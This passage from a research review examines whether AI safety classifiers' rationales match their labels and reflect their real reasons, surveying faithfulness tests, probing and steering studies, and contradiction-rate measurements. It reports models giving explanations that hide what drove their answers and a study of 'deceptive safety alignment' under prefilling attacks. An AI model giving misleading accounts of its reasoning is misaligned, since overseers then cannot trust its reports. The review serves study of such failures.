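Na's results and those of Chegini and colleagues agree more closely for classifiers that must raise very few false alarms. Both measured recall with the threshold set so that the classifier blocked at most 1% of harmless items. LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items, and the reasoning classifier that Na compared it with caught 10.1%. In the study by Chegini and colleagues, the fine-tuned Llama model caught 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

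The Llama comparison is better evidence than the LeanGuard comparison that reasoning causes the loss, because LeanGuard also differs in architecture from the model it was compared with. Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to overconfidence. After reasoning, most of the model's scores were close to 0 or 1, even when the label was wrong. Without reasoning, more of the scores fell in the middle.

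Suppose a forum has 900 harmless posts and its operator can tolerate nine false alarms. If 40 harmless posts score above 0.99, the operator needs an even higher threshold to let 31 of them through, and many harmful posts will fall below it too. If the same 40 posts score between 0.3 and 0.7, a threshold of 0.8 lets them all through and still catches any harmful post that scores above it.

This overconfidence counts against the idea that the label is fixed in advance and the rationale has no effect, because the scores before and after reasoning should then be similar. Na could reply that the text merely amplifies an early leaning, which may be true of many items but can't explain the prompt that went from 9% to 99%.

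### Reading and steering an early answer

The most detailed evidence for early commitment comes from outside safety classification. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied five Gemma and Qwen models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions: whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport was plausible.

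For each model and task, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity just before it began reasoning on 500 training questions. They averaged the activity separately for questions where the final answer was "yes" and where it was "no", and used the difference between the averages as a probe. They then scored the probe on 500 new questions using AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

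| Task | AUC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Social acceptability | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Sport | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped the models most. This fits the idea that models settle easy questions early and work out harder ones in the text.

A probe may predict an answer that the model hasn't yet chosen. If a sentence describes someone using an iPhone at Iwo Jima, the answer is nearly obvious, and any good internal summary of the sentence would reveal it. To test whether the probe's direction influences the answer, Cox and colleagues repeatedly pushed a model's internal activity along that direction, towards "yes" or "no", while the model wrote. This changed answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions did, especially in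 the larger models.

Cox and colleagues applied the push while the model wrote both its reasoning and its final answer, so some of the effect may come from directly favouring one answer word. They acknowledge this and leave open whether the push changed an early commitment.

Some of the altered outputs contradicted themselves. In one, a model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. In others, the model invented a false fact to support the new answer. A judge model classified 200 altered outputs and found 40 in which the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow. These outputs show one way to produce contradictions, but the figure doesn't measure how often they occur naturally.

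The researchers also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, which changed the answer in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, the models changed their answers much more often, in 52% to 78% of cases on the anachronism task. A model could often answer without its rationale, but a misleading rationale could still change its early answer.

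It is unclear how far this applies to newer reasoning models. Cox and colleagues repeated the probing and steering on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, from the family on which OpenAI based gpt-oss-safeguard. The probe was much weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering had barely more effect than an unrelated push. They suggest that such models work out more of the answer in the text they write.

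But safety decisions may be easier to predict early. Ri and colleagues tested four reasoning models, including GPT-OSS 20B, and predicted refusals from internal activity at the first reasoning token with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found early signals for another kind of decision, whether to call an external tool. Steering changed that decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the change.

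A label could also settle partway through the rationale. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) that reasoning models typically move from temporary guesses to a stable answer well before they stop writing, often in a single step. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of performance. The opening of a rationale may therefore help determine the label even when the rest has no effect.

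### What the view predicts about disagreement

Contradictions between the rationale and the label should be rare whether one early judgement produces both or the model bases the label on the rationale. A low rate therefore can't show which account is right, and the contradictions themselves are more informative than their rate.

In Na's view, a contradiction arises when the label and rationale differ even though both come from the same early judgement. This should happen most often on borderline items. A model that leans only slightly towards "unsafe" might write a rationale for "safe" and then revert to "unsafe" for the label. *Committed Before Reasoning* describes a similar pattern, in which the reasoning is often sound but the answer doesn't follow from it.

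An operator could test this by collecting outputs whose rationale and label disagree, then asking the model to label the same items again without a rationale. Suppose the rationale argued for "safe" but the label was "unsafe". If the model still answers "unsafe" without the rationale, it probably settled on that label early and kept it despite what it wrote. If it answers "safe", its early judgement agreed with the rationale, and the error more likely arose when it produced the label. Borderline items would need several samples, since their labels may vary by chance. Neither Na nor Chegini and colleagues report such a test.

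## The view that agreement does not show the stated reasons are the real ones

A rationale can match its label and still misreport what produced the label. For example, a classifier that approves every post about home repairs could cite the exception for advertised numbers when it approves a post about Dave's Boilers.

On this view, agreement between a classifier's rationale and its label proves much less than a contradiction does. If the policy is clear about an item, a contradiction proves that the rationale or the label is wrong. But a classifier that makes up plausible reasons for its labels will nearly always write rationales that match them, so agreement does not show that the stated reasons are the real ones.

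A match between rationale and label is weak evidence that the stated reasons are the real ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that the two match in 99% of outputs from a classifier that reports its real reasons, and in 97% of outputs from one that makes them up. A match then multiplies the odds that the reasons are real by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02, which would raise a 50% probability to about 50.5%.

People may give agreement between a label and its rationale more weight than this view supports. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which readers often found a model's explanation persuasive even though the model's answer was wrong. A moderator who reads a fluent rationale next to a matching label may check the post less carefully.

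Researchers have developed several tests of faithfulness, mostly for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. None of the studies below tested a dedicated safety classifier, so the moderation examples are hypothetical illustrations of each test.

### Inserting a word that changes the label

Suppose someone adds the word "finally" to the boiler post, so that it begins "Dave's Boilers finally fixed our heating". The label changes to "unsafe", and the rationale now reads, "The post gives out Dave's phone number, which the rule forbids." The rationale and label agree, but the number was also in the post when the label was "safe", so it can't explain the change on its own. The rationale doesn't mention "finally".

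*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this test. In one example, a model reads about a man in a black suit and has to say whether "A tall person in a suit" follows. It answers that the text doesn't settle the matter, since not all men are tall. When the researchers change the second sentence to "a blue suit", the model correctly switches to "contradiction", but explains that a man is not a tall person. The explanation doesn't mention the colour, even though adding "blue" changed the answer.

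The researchers tested four ways of training a small language model, T5, to explain its answers. They looked for inserted words that changed the model's answer but went unmentioned in its explanation, using a second model trained to find them as well as random adjectives and adverbs. With the worst of the four methods on each of three datasets, they found such an insertion for 37%, 52% and 59% of items.

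Those figures are the share of items for which the search, after several attempts, found at least one insertion that exposed a bad explanation. They don't show that up to 59% of the original explanations were false, and Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading them as an overall rate. They also concede that an insertion might affect the label indirectly. "Finally" could make the boiler post read like a complaint, which might lead the classifier to treat the phone number as an invitation to harass Dave, and the number would then be part of the real reason. They expect such cases to be rare but did not check.

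In a second test, the same researchers built a new input from the stated reasons and checked whether the model gave the same answer. For the boiler post, the new input might be "A business advertises this phone number on its van", which should also get "safe". On a dataset about common sense, up to 40% of explanations failed. The test is hard to apply widely, and the researchers found no way to construct the new inputs for one of their three datasets.

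Later work has mostly refined the inserted-word test. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) describes a version in which a GPT model writes 20 different insertions per item, so that they make sense in context. Another problem is that a classifier could pass by copying the whole post into every rationale, since it would then mention every inserted word. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) describes a correlational version, which compares an insertion's effect on the prediction with whether the explanation mentions it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a simple form of the score:

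score = Corr(I, M)

Here I is 1 if the insertion changes the label and 0 otherwise, and M is 1 if the rationale mentions the insertion and 0 otherwise. Suppose 20 of 100 insertions change the label and 80 don't. If the rationale mentions 10 of the 20 and 8 of the 80, the correlation between I and M is about 0.42. If a classifier copied the whole post into its rationale every time, it would mention all 100 insertions, so M would never vary and the correlation would be undefined.

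Changing single words is also a crude way to look for bias. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, used a language model to rewrite whole concepts in the input, then estimated how much each concept affected the answer and compared that with what the explanations implied. On a task about social bias, some explanations hid the bias's influence. A forum could run a similar check by changing only the name in a post from Dave to Mohammed. If the label changes to "unsafe" and the rationale mentions only phone numbers, the operator has found that the name affected the label, which comparing the rationale with the label would not reveal.

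### Noise and important words

*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2021) tests for two other signs that a label and its rationale are connected. Adding noise to the input should make both worse at a similar rate, and the parts of the input that matter most for the label should also matter for the rationale.

Someone could run the noise test on the boiler post by scrambling more and more of its letters. If the label stays correct long after the rationale has turned into nonsense, the label probably doesn't depend on what the rationale says. The T5 models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested passed both checks, but the researchers describe this kind of association as necessary for a faithful explanation, not as proof of one. Label and rationale could also get worse together because the model produces both from the same damaged text.

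Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, suspect that loose thresholds helped the models pass. They turned the comparison of important words into a continuous score, CC-SHAP, which uses Shapley values. These values estimate how much each part of an input contributes to an output by hiding parts in many combinations. CC-SHAP scores how similar the contributions to the answer are to the contributions to the explanation, from −1 to 1.

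Suppose the business name, the van and the phone number contribute 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to the label, and 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 to the rationale. The score is about 0.40. The label depended mostly on the phone number and the rationale mostly on the van, so a moderator should be suspicious even if the label and rationale agree.

### Searching for contradictory explanations

A model's rationales can also contradict each other. In *Make Up Your Mind!*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) searched for inputs that would make a model give contradictory explanations, such as that an image contains a dog and that the same image doesn't. They tested a leading model of the time, which explained its judgements about pairs of sentences, and found a significant number of such explanations.

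On the forum, a tester might keep the sentence about Dave's van and vary the text around it. Suppose the classifier labels one version "safe" because the number is on a company van, and another "unsafe" because no business has advertised the number. These rationales contradict each other, but each agrees with its own label, so a count of disagreements between rationales and labels would miss the contradiction.

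Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), argues that both rationales may accurately describe the model's reasons. The model may actually have treated the van differently in the two cases. The fault would then lie in how it makes decisions.

### Whether the tests measure faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness, because faithfulness concerns the process inside the model and the tests mostly compare its outputs. A model's explanations could stay consistent with its answers under every edit even if separate parts of the model produced the two. They compare such testing to a police interrogation, in which it may take hours to catch a suspect in a lie, and say a true test would be more like a lie detector, which uses internal signs that are harder to suppress. They include their own test, CC-SHAP, in this criticism, although they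 think it comes somewhat closer to measuring faithfulness.

To support the argument, the researchers ran eight existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 items per task. The share of explanations that passed varied widely between tests. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model on one dataset, it ranged from 1% to 65%. GPT-2, a much weaker model, got 0% on some tests and 100% on others because its answers hardly ever changed when the researchers edited the text. The tests therefore can't be interchangeable measures of one property, although one of them could still measure faithfulness correctly while the others fail.

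Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to settle this by creating cases with known answers. They changed the facts a model relies on, mainly by putting false ones in its prompt. When asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one altered model should say no based on the false fact that she is a researcher, and another should say no based on the false fact that she is a lawyer. Each explanation is faithful for one model and unfaithful for the other. A useful test should give the faithful explanation a higher score, and guessing would do so half the time.

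None of the seven tests Zaman and Srivastava tried beat guessing across both models and all four tasks. The most reliable one, which rewords the start of the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, beat guessing in five of eight comparisons. The inserted-word test scored zero in all eight, but this exaggerates its weakness, because the test returns only a pass or a fail and their measure counts a tie as a miss. If neither explanation mentions a random inserted word, both get the same result. The zero shows that the test can't rank two explanations of the same answer, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a failure on the test is informative. The altered facts also may not always have taken effect, especially on the analogy task, where the researchers' own check gave poor results.

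The best reply to Parcalabescu and Frank is to redefine faithfulness. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do on related inputs, which can be checked without looking inside the model. For example, if a classifier's stated reason for approving Dave's number is that a business advertises it, a reader should be able to predict that the classifier will reject Dave's home number.

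In their experiment, other language models made the predictions, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of related questions. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%.

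One objection is that any sensible explanation might help, whoever wrote it. To test this, the researchers substituted explanations from other models that had given the same answer. Gains for the five model families were 28% to 33% with these explanations, compared with 30% to 36% with the models' own. So most of the benefit came from having a reasonable account of the case, and only about 2 to 4 percentage points came from the model explaining itself. That difference is small, but it appeared in every family, which is evidence that models' explanations contain some information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

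This evidence doesn't justify trusting an individual rationale. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all the predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The average gain was lowest, at 6%, on moral dilemmas like this one. These are probably closer to moderation than the study's other tasks, such as predicting diabetes from a patient's record. Mayne and colleagues say that an average like theirs may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. They also leave open what happens when a model has a reason to mislead.

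Parcalabescu and Frank are right that passing such tests can't prove an explanation gives the real reasons for a label, but their argument is weaker when an explanation fails. If adding "finally" reliably changes a label, the word affects the label, whatever happens inside the model, and a rationale that omits the word leaves out a cause.

The test is hard to run reliably. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that language models can give different answers to the same input from one run to the next, and that removing a comma can change an answer. An edited input may also look so unnatural that the model refuses to respond. A forum that ran the test would need to run each version of a post several times and compare the results with those from edits that shouldn't matter. Even then, it would have nothing definitive to check its results against. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026)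 and *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) both describe the existing measures as proxies, and the latter recommends using several together.

### Asking a model to stand by its reasons

The study closest to safety classification is *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (Mothilal, Roy and colleagues, 2025). It treats an explanation as an argument and tests whether the model will uphold it under questioning, without editing the post. The researchers prompted four general-purpose models to judge toxicity, Ministral-8B and three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each model read 1,024 texts from each of five datasets: CivilComments, HateXplain, RealToxicityPrompts, Implicit Toxicity and ToxiGen.

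The researchers question the model in three stages. First, they ask whether a text is toxic and have the model list its reasons. Next, they show it the text with the full list and ask whether any additional reason is required, once for reasons found in the text and once for reasons that depend on outside information. Finally, if the model labeled the text toxic, they show it one of its reasons at a time and ask whether more reasons are required. If it labeled the text non-toxic, they show it the list with one reason missing and ask the same question.

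Six metrics score the answers. They use the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave the words it wrote, and how similar the reasons are to one another or to the text.

| Metric | What it measures | Better score |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of support | Whether the reasons are confident and relevant to the text | High |
| Diversity in support | Whether confident reasons differ from one another | High |
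| Unused internal information | How confident and new any extra reasons from the text are | Low |
| Unused external information | The same for extra reasons from outside the text | Low |
| Reason sufficiency | Whether one reason is enough for "toxic" | High |
| Reason necessity | Whether "non-toxic" needs every reason | High |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored well on the first two metrics and upheld its full list of reasons on more than 90% of samples. But it accepted a single reason as sufficient in only 8% to 30% of its decisions, depending on the dataset, with sufficiency scores between 0.06 and 0.14.

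The 8-billion version accepted single reasons much more often, in 73% to 81% of decisions, and scored about 0.36. Its answers about the full list were less coherent. It answered that the list was sufficient on about 40% to 60% of samples, yet added more reasons at least 80% of the time. The 3-billion Llama and Ministral often repeated that the text was toxic instead of answering the question.

The averages can mislead. The largest Llama scores worst on unused information, but the metrics cover only the cases in which it added reasons, usually fewer than 10% of the total. Ministral scores best on necessity, but mainly because it requested more reasons almost regardless of what it was given.

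Some of the apparent inconsistency may come from the prompts, which include a question about whether an additional reason is required, followed by an instruction to provide any additional reasons the model has identified. A model that answers "no" and then lists two more could be following instructions, since a reason can be worth adding without being required. The models also keep no memory between stages, and the prompts don't identify the reasons as the model's own. A model that rejects the list is therefore criticising an argument without knowing its source, which isn't quite the same as knowingly retracting its own reasons.

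The sufficiency metric also assumes that any one reason for calling a text toxic should be enough, which is debatable. Mothilal and colleagues argue that a text with one clear kind of harm is harmful even if it has no others. That is reasonable for a threat, but less so for "the tone is aggressive" or "the text contains swearing", which many policies allow. A forum might remove a post only if it combines swearing, a neighbour's name and a call for others to join in. Each reason would count towards removal without being enough alone. The samples include texts with toxicity scores of only 0.5 to 0.6, where several weak reasons could plausibly add up.

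The first prompt makes this worse because it specifies that the reasons be "non-redundant and jointly sufficient". If each reason were enough alone, the others would arguably be redundant. The largest Llama accepted its reasons together but rejected them individually, as one might expect if it had followed the instruction, so its low sufficiency scores are poor evidence that it reasons badly about toxicity.

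Nobody has yet compared the metrics with an outside standard, and Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that they lack one. They ran sanity checks on one model and one dataset. In one check, strength of support fell by 17% when they swapped reasons between texts, but they also halved the confidence attached to each swapped reason, which would lower the score by itself.

Even a model with perfect scores could be defending reasons that had not produced its label.

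## How often labels and rationales disagree

Few researchers have counted how often safety classifiers' rationales and labels disagree, although doing so requires only the classifier's outputs. Wang and colleagues point out that most work on classifiers that write rationales still evaluates mainly label accuracy. The clearest direct measurement is in *SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025), a study of hate-speech classifiers that found contradictions in 0.4% to 3.6% of outputs. Studies of other kinds of models have reported rates as high as 26% without any attack on the model, but they counted different things.

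### Three ways to count

The easiest method is to show a judge model the rationale and the label together and ask whether they agree. The judge can be a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt, or an entailment model, which is trained to determine whether one text follows from another. However, seeing the label can influence how the judge interprets the rationale. Suppose a rationale for the boiler post reads, "This is Dave's number, and the rule protects private people, but he may be running a business." A judge could treat the last clause as the conclusion if the label is "safe" and as an aside if the label is "unsafe", and so count both outputs as agreement.

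Hiding the label from the reader avoids this. A person or a model reads the rationale and names the label it implies, and a program compares that answer with the classifier's label. The evaluator in the REALGUARD paper works roughly this way. The reader needs a "cannot tell" option, because guesses on ambiguous rationales would count as disagreements about half the time.

People can also compare labels with rationales themselves, although they can usually read only a small sample. That is enough to rule out a high rate of contradictions, but not a low one. If an annotator finds no contradictions in 100 outputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

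### Rationales that state their label

Many rationales name their label, which makes the hidden-label method less informative. Researchers call this label leakage. Suppose a classifier labels the boiler post "unsafe" and writes, "A business advertises this number, which the rule allows, so the post is unsafe." A reader who relies on the last few words will find that the rationale agrees with the label, although the reasons support "safe".

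*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase and colleagues, 2020) presents a correction for a related measure of how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answer. As in the test by Mayne and colleagues, the observer predicts first without the explanation and then with it, and the score is the improvement. But if the explanation simply states the answer, the improvement doesn't measure the quality of the reasons.

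To correct for this, Hase and colleagues first check whether the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone. If so, they count the explanation as leaking. They then calculate the average improvement separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and give the two results equal weight:

LAS = ½ × (gain with leaking explanations + gain with non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 of 100 rationales leak their label, and an observer who sees only the posts correctly predicts 70% of the labels in both the leaking and non-leaking groups. With the rationales, the observer correctly predicts every label in the leaking group but still 70% in the other. The plain average improvement is 27 percentage points, and the corrected average is 15.

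*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) notes that very frequent leakage can overwhelm the correction. In this example, half of the corrected score already depends on ten rationales, and if 99 of the 100 leaked, that half would depend on just one.

The correction also doesn't transfer directly to counting disagreements. A rationale leaks if an observer can predict the label from it, which is almost the same as the rationale agreeing with a label the observer can't see. The non-leaking group therefore contains all the disagreements, along with rationales that imply no label. Giving that group half the weight would exaggerate how common disagreements are.

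A better adaptation would delete the phrases that name the label before showing the rationale to the reader, who would then have to rely on the reasons. The deletion is only for measurement, since Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault in itself, and a moderator would probably prefer a rationale that states its conclusion.

### Contradictions in hate-speech classifiers

Nghiem and colleagues trained two models, a T5 with 3 billion parameters and a Llama with 8 billion, to explain and then label social media posts in three tasks. HateXplain uses the labels "normal", "offensive" and "hate". Latent Hate uses "not hate", "implicit hate" and "explicit hate". The Implicit Hate task sorts posts already known to be hateful into six kinds, such as irony and threats. The test sets contained up to 1,200 posts for each of the first two tasks and 900 for the third.

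GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each explanation entailed its label, contradicted it or was neutral. A fourth category, "undefined", covered outputs with a missing label or explanation. Unlike the judge in the ConsisGuard paper, it did not receive the original post, so it had less opportunity to confuse a label that contradicted its explanation with one that was wrong.

The researchers also tried cross-training, in which each model learned from explanations that the other had written. These are the shares of outputs that the judge called contradictory:

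| Task | T5 | T5, cross-trained | Llama | Llama, cross-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Latent Hate | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| Implicit Hate | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 2.8% |

Cross-training raised the disagreement rate in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points. The paper's text gives the increase as 2–3%, which is higher than most of these figures. Cross-training also gave T5 its best F1 scores on all three tasks, so a model can become more accurate while its labels and rationales disagree slightly more often.

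Some of the rates depend on very few posts. On Implicit Hate, 0.4% is about four posts out of 900, and given sampling error, the true rate could be roughly 0.2% to 1.1%. The gap between 0.4% and 0.8% could therefore be due to chance. Llama's rise on the same task, from about four posts to about 25, is much harder to attribute to chance.

To check the judge, one of the researchers graded 150 random outputs using the same instructions. The two sets of grades had a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is very good agreement, but at the rates in the table, 150 random outputs would include only about three contradictions. If a sample contained seven contradictions and the judge missed one, kappa would also be 0.92. The check is good evidence that the judge rarely reports contradictions that aren't there, but weaker evidence about how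 many it misses.

The judge never called an explanation neutral towards its label. Perhaps every explanation either supported or contradicted its label, since the prompt asked the models to explain why the post should have that label. Label leakage may also have contributed. In one of the paper's examples, the explanation ends by calling the post "an example of implicit hate", which makes it look consistent with that label regardless of the reasoning before it.

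Undefined outputs were sometimes more common than contradictions. For the cross-trained T5 on HateXplain, 1.8% of outputs were undefined and 1.5% were contradictory. Counting both as disagreements would raise the rate from 1.5% to 3.3%.

Nghiem and colleagues also read the contradictory outputs and found that Llama's explanations often mentioned something negative or offensive in a post and then ended with "normal". T5's tended to give a label at the beginning and reject it at the end. On Implicit Hate, both models often justified a label with the definition of a different one. Every post in that task is hateful, so a contradiction there is only about the kind of hate. The other two tasks are more relevant to an operator who only needs to separate harmful posts from harmless ones, although their figures may also include confusion between harmful labels, such as "offensive" and "hate".

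When an explanation supported its label, the judge then checked it against the label's written definition. Between 0.9% and 3.6% of these explanations conflicted with the definition. This check is close to a test of policy grounding, and the results suggest that explanations misapplied the definitions about as often as they contradicted the labels.

In a separate exercise, the researchers gave both models the correct labels for 384 HateXplain posts and asked them to explain why those labels applied. In 42 cases (11%), the models still concluded with a different label. The researchers needed both models' labels to match, so a post probably counted toward the 42 if either model changed the label, and the rate for each model may be lower.

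Nghiem and colleagues attribute these cases to habits from earlier training. The cases aren't necessarily disagreements between label and rationale, because the rationale may fully support the label the model substituted. But they matter to developers who produce training rationales by giving a model the correct label, since some of those rationales may argue for a different label.

### An audit of wrong verdicts

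*GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on household safety. Each model was given a picture of a room and judged whether carrying out an instruction there would be safe. For example, lighting a candle on a coffee table is safe, but putting the lit candle on a windowsill near curtains is not. The models wrote a rationale and then a verdict of "Safe" or "Unsafe". These general-purpose models were not moderating text, but their output has the same form as a rationale-first classifier's.

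The 16 models made 19,136 errors, and GPT-5.2 audited the rationale for every one. It worked from text alone: the instruction, a written description of the scene, a reference explanation of the hazard, and the model's output. It answered three yes-or-no questions:

1. Did the rationale identify the relevant object or condition?
2. Did it apply the right safety rule or physical mechanism?
3. Did the verdict follow from the level of risk that the rationale described?

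In their main results, Lu and colleagues assign each error to the first question answered "no", which attributes 1.3% of errors to inconsistency between the rationale and the verdict. But a rationale that overlooks the curtains and also contradicts its own verdict counts only under the first question. When they counted every "no" to the third question, they found 1,325 inconsistent outputs, or 6.9% of errors, which is the better measure of how often a wrong verdict contradicts its rationale. About four-fifths of those 1,325 outputs had already failed one of the first two questions.

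The verdict contradicted the rationale more often in false alarms (15.3%) than in missed hazards (5.3%). But missed hazards were about five times as common, so they still accounted for about 850 of the 1,325 inconsistent outputs. The rate ranged from 1.5% to 13.9% of errors across the 12 models in the main comparison, which excludes the judge and three Google models.

These figures don't give an overall rate, because Lu and colleagues didn't audit the correct verdicts. At least 2.7% of the models' 48,384 verdicts were inconsistent, but the true rate depends on how many of the 29,248 unaudited verdicts were also inconsistent.

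Two examples show how fine the judge's distinctions can be. A model asked about changing a light bulb wrote that electric shock could occur if the lamp stayed plugged in and that there was a risk of shock, but answered "Safe". The judge called this inconsistent. Another model, asked about emptying a grill's drip pan, mentioned fire and burns but answered "Safe" as long as the user made sure the grease was cool. The judge accepted this answer because it followed from the model's assumption, although nothing in the picture supported it. The judge might have accepted the first answer too if the model had added "assuming the user unplugs the lamp".

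### Reasoning models that answer users

Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, found much higher rates, but in models that reason in writing about a user's harmful request and then reply to it, rather than in classifiers. These models produce no safety label to compare with the reasoning, so the researchers graded the reasoning and the reply separately and counted a mismatch whenever one was safe and the other unsafe.

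Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, graded the reply. The reasoning counted as safe if Qwen3Guard rated all of it safe, or if a judge model found at least one sentence identifying the request as harmful and giving that as a reason not to help. The researchers call a mismatch between the reasoning and the reply "deceptive safety alignment", though the measurement does not show whether a model intended to deceive anyone.

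| Model | StrongReject (313 requests) | SafeChain (500 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.0% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 8B version | 2.6% | 15.0% |
| Gemma4-8B | 5.8% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Llama 8B version | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2 14B version | 26.2% | 20.2% |

The researchers then repeated the test with prefilling, an attack in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reasoning. The rate rose in nine of the ten comparisons and reached 37.4% for Gemma on StrongReject.

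The more common mismatch was unsafe reasoning followed by a safe reply. This can happen when a model starts planning how to help with a harmful request and then refuses. This mismatch has no close equivalent in a safety classifier, which judges someone else's text rather than deciding whether to write something harmful itself. The test also used only harmful requests, so it didn't measure how often the models' reasoning and replies differ on harmless ones.

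Three people reviewed 100 outputs from the DeepSeek-R1 Qwen2 model, and their majority verdict matched the automated method's category in 92 cases. The method had flagged 18 mismatches. The reviewers confirmed 11 of the 13 with unsafe reasoning and a safe reply, and four of the five with the opposite pattern. They also found mismatches in five of the 82 outputs that the method had not flagged. By the reviewers' judgement, there were at least 20 mismatches, and the method put 15 of them in the right category. It missed about a quarter of the mismatches despite the 92% agreement rate.

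Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, used a broader definition of inconsistency. Santano had Claude Opus 4.6 compare the reasoning with the answer in transcripts of three general-purpose models taking safety evaluations. Of Santano's six kinds of inconsistency, "reasoning reversal" is the closest to disagreement between a rationale and a label. Others include reasoning too thin to have produced the answer and reasoning that raises points not reflected in the answer. Hedging or considering both sides did not count as inconsistency.

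Rates ranged from 0% to 26%, depending on the model and the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, on multiple-choice questions about how AI models are trained, but its rate on open-ended moral questions was only 1%. Santano suggests that some models shorten or abandon their reasoning when they have to answer with a single letter. Gemini's figures are also hard to interpret because Santano received only a summary of its reasoning, which could omit the step that led to the answer.

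Santano validated the judge on 60 transcripts, more than half of which contained a deliberately inserted inconsistency. The judge reached 96% precision and 71% recall overall, but correctly identified none of the five transcripts in which the reasoning contradicted itself. A smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had much lower recall on several kinds of inconsistency. A lower inconsistency rate from a weaker judge might therefore only mean that it missed more cases.

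### Why judges miscount

Judge models often fail to distinguish between mentioning a risk and finding one. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, a study of assistants that answer questions using retrieved documents, some of which are misleading. Three Qwen2.5 judge models rated how dangerous the answers were, and people rated 194 of the same answers.

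| Rater | Answers rated dangerous | Safe answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People | 15% | n/a |
| Judge with 14 billion parameters | 32% | 24% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 41% | 38% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 55% | 50% |

The judges overestimated danger by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. Their main mistake was flagging answers that acknowledged a risk but declined to give harmful advice. The judges were small models, and the largest was the most accurate, so a stronger judge would probably make this mistake less often.

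The errors also distorted comparisons. According to the smallest judge, a prompt asking Mistral-7B to reconcile conflicting evidence raised its share of dangerous answers from 18% to 57%. In human ratings, the share barely changed, from 6% to 5%. Yu and colleagues suggest that such prompts make judges more sensitive to discussion of risk.

Something similar could have affected the hate-speech results. Cross-training made each model's explanations closer in style to the other's, so part of the rise in contradictions might come from how the judge scores the new style. Nghiem and colleagues' human check makes a large effect unlikely, but the rise is only 0.5 to 2.4 points, so a small effect could still account for much of it.

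Safety rationales are especially easy to misread this way because they often mention a risk in order to dismiss it. Suppose the rationale for the boiler post is, "Sharing private numbers puts people at risk, and this post contains a number, but a business advertises it." A judge that gives too much weight to the first half will infer "unsafe". If the classifier's label is "safe", the judge will report under-enforcement that did not happen. If the label is "unsafe", the judge will record agreement and miss a real case of over-enforcement. This mistake can therefore make under-enforcement look too common and over-enforcement look too rare.

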